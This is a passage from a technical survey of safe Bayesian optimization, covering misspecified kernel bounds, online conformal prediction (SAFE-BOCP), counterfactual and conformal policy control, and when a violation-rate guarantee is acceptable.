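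The impossibility argument still applies. The one-dimensional tests used up to 513 points, about 0.004 apart, and a smooth dip between two neighbouring points would not change any reading. Extra smoothness guarantees that the predicted rate will eventually appear, but it may not have appeared on the grids used so far.

The method does not yet handle noise. If two readings 0.01 mA apart differ by 0.1 because of noise, any function through both has a norm of at least 10 under the stimulator's kernel, even if the true function is almost flat. The algorithms also need safe access to the whole domain, and they need grids that become impractical in high dimensions. They do not cover the squared-exponential kernel, for which the sharp convergence results are missing.

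SafeOpt's problem doesn't meet these conditions, because the algorithm may not measure an unsafe setting to find out how rough the function is there. The conditions suit the task of replacing a slow controller with a fast approximation, because an engineer can run the slow controller on a computer for any state, without noise or danger. For a simulated chemical reactor, the first algorithm estimated the controller's norm at 46. An approximation fitted to 50 random points then stayed within the resulting error bound at all 10,000 points of a grid.

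### Theorems that still assume a known bound

Most new theory still assumes the norm bound is known. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) makes this assumption, which it notes is common, while extending confidence bands to non-Gaussian noise.

*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) assumes a known norm bound for each component of a machine's unknown dynamics. When the model is too uncertain to certify any control input, the controller tries informative inputs until it can certify one again. The proof requires the controller to collect enough measurements before the machine reaches the edge of the safe region, and the required number grows with the square of the multiplier. If the norm bound makes up most of the multiplier, tripling it means taking about nine times as many measurements in the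 same time. A user who sets the bound too low may therefore both trust a band that is too narrow and measure too slowly.

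## Guarantees when the function may lie outside the class

Every agnostic theorem so far assumes that the true function belongs to a known class, which limits either its norm or, for LoSBO, its slope. Learning theorists use "agnostic" for guarantees without such an assumption, and two approaches in safe learning move towards them. One allows the function to lie outside the class by a known distance. The other assumes nothing about the function, but only limits the share of unsafe trials instead of ruling them out.

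### A known distance from the class

In *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Ilija Bogunovic and Andreas Krause assume that some function $\tilde f$ with norm at most $B$ satisfies

$$|f(x) - \tilde f(x)| \le \zeta \quad\text{for every } x.$$

The true function $f$ may have a much larger norm than $B$, or lie outside the RKHS. With a universal kernel, every continuous function is within any distance $\zeta$ of some function in the RKHS, so the assumption restricts $f$ only once the user has fixed both $B$ and $\zeta$.

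Compared with readings of $\tilde f$, the actual readings contain an extra error of up to $\zeta$ that repeated measurement does not average out. If $w_i(x)$ is the weight of the $i$-th reading in the estimate at $x$, these errors shift the estimate by at most

$$\zeta\sum_{i=1}^t |w_i(x)| \;\le\; \zeta\sqrt{t}\,\Big(\sum_{i=1}^t w_i(x)^2\Big)^{1/2} \;\le\; \frac{\zeta\sqrt t}{\sigma}\,\sigma_t(x).$$

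The last step holds because $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i(x)^2$ is one of the two parts of the posterior variance. Therefore, if $\beta_t$ is a valid multiplier for functions in the class, the band for $\tilde f$ needs the multiplier $\beta_t + \zeta\sqrt t/\sigma$.

A safe algorithm has to bound $f$ itself, which may be lower than $\tilde f$ by another $\zeta$. Yu, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Large Language Models to Compile Task-Relevant Context into Bayesian Optimisation*, prove the corresponding band:

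$$|f(x)-\mu_t(x)| \le \Big(\beta_t + \frac{\zeta\sqrt t}{\sigma}\Big)\sigma_t(x) + \zeta.$$

They use it only to bound regret. There, the final $\zeta$ raises every upper edge equally, so it does not affect the choice of setting. In safe learning, $\zeta$ lowers every lower edge, so the safe set shrinks. In the stimulator example with a norm bound of 1.1, $\delta = 1\%$ and $\zeta = 0.05$, the multiplier rises from 5.3 to 6.0 and the lower edge at 1 mA falls from 0.46 to 0.34.

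More data can make this band wider because of the factor $\sqrt t$. After 10,000 readings at 1 mA, the allowance for a shifted estimate at 1.5 mA would be 23.5 comfort points. The sum $\zeta\sum_i|w_i(x)|$ is only 0.044, and the algorithm can compute it directly, so a safe algorithm should use it instead.

No amount of data removes the allowance completely. Suppose $f$ is $\zeta$ above $\tilde f$ at every measured setting and $\zeta$ below it at an untried neighbour. An estimate based on the measurements can then overstate $f$ at the neighbour by up to about $2\zeta$.

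### Regret that grows in proportion to time

When Bogunovic and Krause add up the widened bands over a run of GP-UCB, the misspecification contributes a term of order $\zeta\,T\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ to the regret bound, so the bound on the average loss per trial no longer tends to zero.

Some loss proportional to $T$ is unavoidable. A function that is zero everywhere except at one point, where it equals $\zeta$, lies within $\zeta$ of the zero function, whose norm is 0. An algorithm that never tries that point gets only zeros, even if its readings are exact, and loses $\zeta$ in every round. Safety has a similar problem. The function could drop by $\zeta$ at any untried point without affecting any reading, so the algorithm has to keep a margin of at least $\zeta$ above the threshold.

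The user has to know $\zeta$ to set this margin. Bogunovic and Krause also give an algorithm that achieves the same regret, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing $\zeta$. It works in episodes that double in length. In each episode, it measures wherever the posterior variance is largest, then discards settings that look inferior according to the ordinary band. That band may be wrong, so the algorithm may discard the best setting, but it always keeps one that is nearly as good.

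The same approach would not guarantee the safety of a safe algorithm, because the ordinary band could certify settings where $f$ is below the threshold $h$. The shortfall would be small, however. If the ordinary band is valid for $\tilde f$ and its lower edge at $x$ is above $h$, then $f(x)$ is at least $h - \zeta\,(1+\sum_i|w_i(x)|)$. At 1.5 mA in the example, this bound is about 0.1 below the threshold. A clinician who sets the threshold well above the point of real harm can therefore tolerate a small misspecification, but still needs some idea of its size.

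Guarantees under bounded misspecification thus still require a class, though a larger one. Yu and colleagues apply their result to optimization programs written by language models and break the distance into contributions from each stage of the program. They point out that they assume the limit on this distance and that their software's checks do not establish it.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces uncertainty intervals that are valid even if the model is wrong. In split conformal prediction, the simplest form, the user trains a model on one data set and measures its errors on another, the calibration set.

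Suppose a model predicts each patient's comfort at 1 mA, and a clinic records how far the prediction exceeded the true comfort for 99 patients who were not in the training data. If a new patient comes from the same population, that patient's error is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 errors, so with probability 95% it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99 recorded errors. Subtracting that recorded error from the new prediction gives a lower bound on comfort that holds with probability 95%. A poor model has large errors and so gives a low bound, but the bound is still valid.

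This argument requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A safe learning algorithm violates this requirement because it chooses each setting based on earlier readings and steadily moves to less familiar settings.

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès developed a version for such cases in 2021, called online conformal prediction. After each round, it checks whether the latest interval contained the true value. It widens the next interval if the latest one missed and narrows it slightly otherwise. The guarantee concerns the share of intervals that miss over a whole run, not the probability that a particular one misses.

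### Adjusting the band after each trial

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, build this idea into SafeOpt. A trial is unsafe if a constraint function $g$ is below zero there. The user chooses the number of trials $T$ and a limit $\alpha$ on the share of unsafe ones. The algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, keeps a running score $A_t$ and updates it after every trial:

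$$A_{t+1} = A_t + \eta\,(v_t - \alpha_0),$$

where $v_t$ is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is a step size. The internal target $\alpha_0$ is

$$\alpha_0 = \frac{1}{T-1}\Big(T\alpha - 1 - \frac{1-A_1}{\eta}\Big).$$

The algorithm clips the score $A_t$ to $[0, 1]$, then sets the multiplier so that a normal variable lies within that many standard deviations of its mean with probability $A_t$. A score of 0.95 gives a multiplier of 1.96, and a score of 0 or less gives 0. If the score is 1 or more, the multiplier is infinite and only the seeds remain in the safe set.

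Suppose a film service makes 10 recommendations to a user, accepts at most 40% bad ones, and sets $\eta = 0.5$ and $A_1 = 0.5$. Then $\alpha_0 = 2/9$, so each good recommendation lowers the score by 0.11 and each bad one raises it by 0.39. A run could look like this:

| Trial | Score | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | good |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.51 | bad |
| 3 | 0.78 | 1.22 | bad |
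| 4 | 1.17 | infinite | good (seed) |
| 5 | 1.06 | infinite | good (seed) |
| 6 | 0.94 | 1.91 | good |
| 7 | 0.83 | 1.38 | bad |
| 8 | 1.22 | infinite | good (seed) |
| 9 | 1.11 | infinite | good (seed) |
| 10 | 1.00 | infinite | good (seed) |

Three of the ten recommendations were bad, which is within the limit. A fourth was impossible because the score never fell below 1 again.

### The deterministic guarantee

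Zhang and colleagues prove that, with exact readings of $g$, the share of unsafe trials over the whole run is certain to be at most $\alpha$. An unsafe trial can happen only while the score is below 1, so the score cannot exceed $1 + \eta(1-\alpha_0)$, and this limits the number of violations. The proof requires safe seeds but no kernel, norm bound or slope limit. It would also hold if $g$ changed during the run, as long as the seeds stayed safe.

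Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for every positive $\alpha$, but their proof requires $\alpha_0$ to be nonnegative, which means $T\alpha \geq 1 + (1-A_1)/\eta$. With 50 trials and a limit of 1%, $T\alpha$ is only 0.5, so the condition fails for any settings. The first trial may be unsafe, and that alone would make the share of unsafe trials 2%.

The limit also applies only to the complete run. In the film example, two of the first three recommendations were bad, so a user who left at that point would have seen 67% bad recommendations. The theorem also does not cover the setting that the algorithm recommends at the end, which may be one it has never tried. If readings are exact, the user can avoid this risk by keeping to settings that have already proved safe.

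This guarantee does not depend on the Gaussian process. The same limit would hold for an algorithm that picked settings at random, counted its violations, and returned permanently to a seed once it had used up its allowance. A good model only helps the algorithm find better settings before the allowance runs out.

The update also makes the algorithm less careful after a long safe period. In a run of 1,000 trials with a limit of 5%, $\eta = 2$ and $A_1 = 0$, the score is about −49 if the first 500 trials are safe. Even 25 unsafe trials in a row would then leave the multiplier at zero, so the algorithm would still try settings whose estimated value was barely above the threshold. By contrast, a run of safe trials does not lower SafeOpt's multiplier.

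### The probabilistic guarantee

If the safety readings are noisy, the algorithm can no longer be sure which trials were unsafe. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a trial as unsafe whenever its reading is below a positive cushion $\omega$. They assume that the noise is independent from trial to trial and that the user knows an upper bound $F^+(\omega)$ on the probability of an error of $\omega$ or more. The cushion is the smallest value that satisfies

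$$F^+(\omega) \le 1-(1-\delta)^{1/T}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm then counts every trial that was really unsafe, and so

$$\Pr\big[\text{share of unsafe trials} \le \alpha\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

This probability is over the noise alone, and the statement holds for every function $g$, so it is agnostic in a strong sense. For 25 trials, $\delta = 10\%$ and normal noise, the cushion is about 2.6 noise standard deviations.

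One step in the published proof, that the share of *counted* violations never exceeds $\alpha$, needs repair because a noisy reading at a safe seed can also fall below the cushion and be counted. The theorem still holds if $\alpha_0$ is not negative, because such a false alarm only makes the algorithm more cautious. However, if the seeds are barely safe, frequent false alarms may keep the algorithm at the seeds for most of the run.

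A user who has no bound on the noise can estimate one from recorded noise samples. This takes a lot of data, because the error in the estimate must be smaller than the tail probability. With 25 trials and $\delta = 10\%$, the paper's formula requires about 130,000 samples for 99% confidence in the estimate.

### The comparison with SafeOpt

In their main synthetic test, Zhang and colleagues compared SAFE-BOCP with SafeOpt on a one-dimensional constraint function with norm 1.69. In some runs, they gave both algorithms a squared-exponential kernel with three times the correct lengthscale. The constraint function has infinite norm under that kernel, so SafeOpt's theorem would not apply with any norm bound.

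One experiment compared SafeOpt under different norm bounds with SAFE-BOCP, which was set to allow at most 10% unsafe trials. Each run had 20 trials with exact readings. When the kernel was correct and the norm bound was at least 1.69, SafeOpt made no unsafe trials, as its theorem guarantees, and reached about 83% of the best possible value, compared with 84.5% for SAFE-BOCP. When the norm bound was too small or the kernel was wrong, more than 10% of SafeOpt's trials were unsafe, while SAFE-BOCP stayed within its limit in every case. With the wrong kernel, SAFE-BOCP reached about 87.5% of the best possible value. SafeOpt scored higher with that kernel, but only by violating the safety constraint.

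SAFE-BOCP's limit was stricter in this test than the stated 10%. With $\eta = 2$ and 20 trials, a single violation keeps the score at 1 or above for the rest of the run. The algorithm can therefore make only one unsafe trial (5%), after which it can only repeat its seed.

In a longer test with 50 trials, the wrong kernel and a 30% limit on the violation rate, SafeOpt exceeded the limit for much of the run. SAFE-BOCP reached 97.5% of the best value by trial 20, whereas SafeOpt levelled off at 94.5%. These results are averages over 1,000 runs.

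With noisy readings, both methods met the probabilistic requirement if the kernel was correct. With the wrong kernel, SafeOpt met it only when the noise was large, because a noisier model gives a wider band. The same pattern appeared in a simulated chemical reactor, where the algorithms chose the temperature and acidity. For that test, Zhang and colleagues simply set SafeOpt's norm bound to 3.

A repeat of the film test used a stricter threshold, counting any rating below 4 as unsafe. In 100 recommendations to each of 10 users, SafeOpt with a guessed norm bound of 3 made unsafe recommendations, while SAFE-BOCP kept the share of unsafe recommendations within each limit tested.

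When readings are exact, these experiments cannot contradict the theorem, because the algorithm enforces the limit by counting. They do show that SAFE-BOCP can find good settings within that limit.

### Safety relative to current practice

Two papers from 2026 use conformal methods to limit the risk of departing from an established policy. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026) consider a drug trial in which a new treatment must not do much worse at lowering a patient's blood pressure than the standard treatment would have. Nobody can observe how the patient would have done on the standard treatment, so they use data from past patients and split conformal prediction to compute an upper bound on that outcome, then pass the comparison to the online method.

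The bound can fail, so the online part needs a stricter target. If the overall limit is 5% and the bound fails for 1% of patients, the target is $(0.05-0.01)/(1-0.01)$, or about 4%. With four such bounds, it would be about 1%. The past patients must be exchangeable with the new ones. If they aren't, for instance because the trial takes place in a hospital with older patients, the researchers must reweight them correctly. In tests on the reactor simulator and the film data, violations stayed below the limit, but the method often returned to the standard option when the permitted difference was small.

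According to their theorem, each individual trial is safe with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The proof does not establish this, because the online method limits only the share of violations over the run. In a run of 100 patients, suppose the third always receives an unsafe treatment and the others never do. The share of violations is 1%, but the third patient's risk is 100%. At most, the proof bounds the risk for a patient picked at random from the run.

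*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy whose risk is known to be acceptable and a more ambitious, untested one. The method limits how much more often the new policy may take an action than the old one did. It reweights the old policy's recorded outcomes to estimate the risk under each possible limit. It starts from the most cautious limit and relaxes it only as long as the estimated risk, corrected for the finite amount of data, stays below the user's tolerance. This keeps the expected loss within the tolerance from the first deployment, without an initial period of learning from violations.

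The method needs no kernel or class of functions, but the old policy must have varied its actions. If a clinician has only ever used 1 and 2 mA, the new policy cannot try 2.5 mA, whatever the limit on the ratio. SafeOpt can try it because it assumes something about how comfort varies between settings.

### When a violation rate is acceptable

To compare the two guarantees, suppose a clinic carries out 100 runs of 100 trials each. If SafeOpt's assumptions hold and $\delta = 5\%$, at most about five of the runs will contain an unsafe trial. A 5% limit on the violation rate, by contrast, allows five unsafe trials in every run.

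Limiting the rate of violations is reasonable if each one does little harm and work can continue afterwards. For example, a viewer who dislikes one film in twenty loses only a few evenings. Prinster and colleagues apply their method to protein design, where a violation means proposing a molecule that cannot be made. They found that a moderate limit on such proposals could even improve the search by reducing wasted evaluations.

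For a drone or a reactor, the first violation may end the run and destroy the machine, so limiting the share of later trials that have violations does not help. The rate also counts all violations equally, so mild discomfort would count as much as a seizure.

Medical trials are harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues motivate their method with a company that tests molecules on patients and wants to limit how many of the molecules cause side effects. As with a Bayesian average, all the harm could fall on one rare type of patient. Avery and colleagues, whose example allows violations in 1% of cases, warn that controlling the violation rate alone is not enough for most high-risk applications, including medicine.

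A designer can use different guarantees for different harms. For a nerve stimulator, the algorithm could use the conformal method to limit the share of uncomfortable trials, and also reject any setting it cannot certify as seizure-free. That certification would still require a norm bound, a slope limit or some other assumption about the patient's response.
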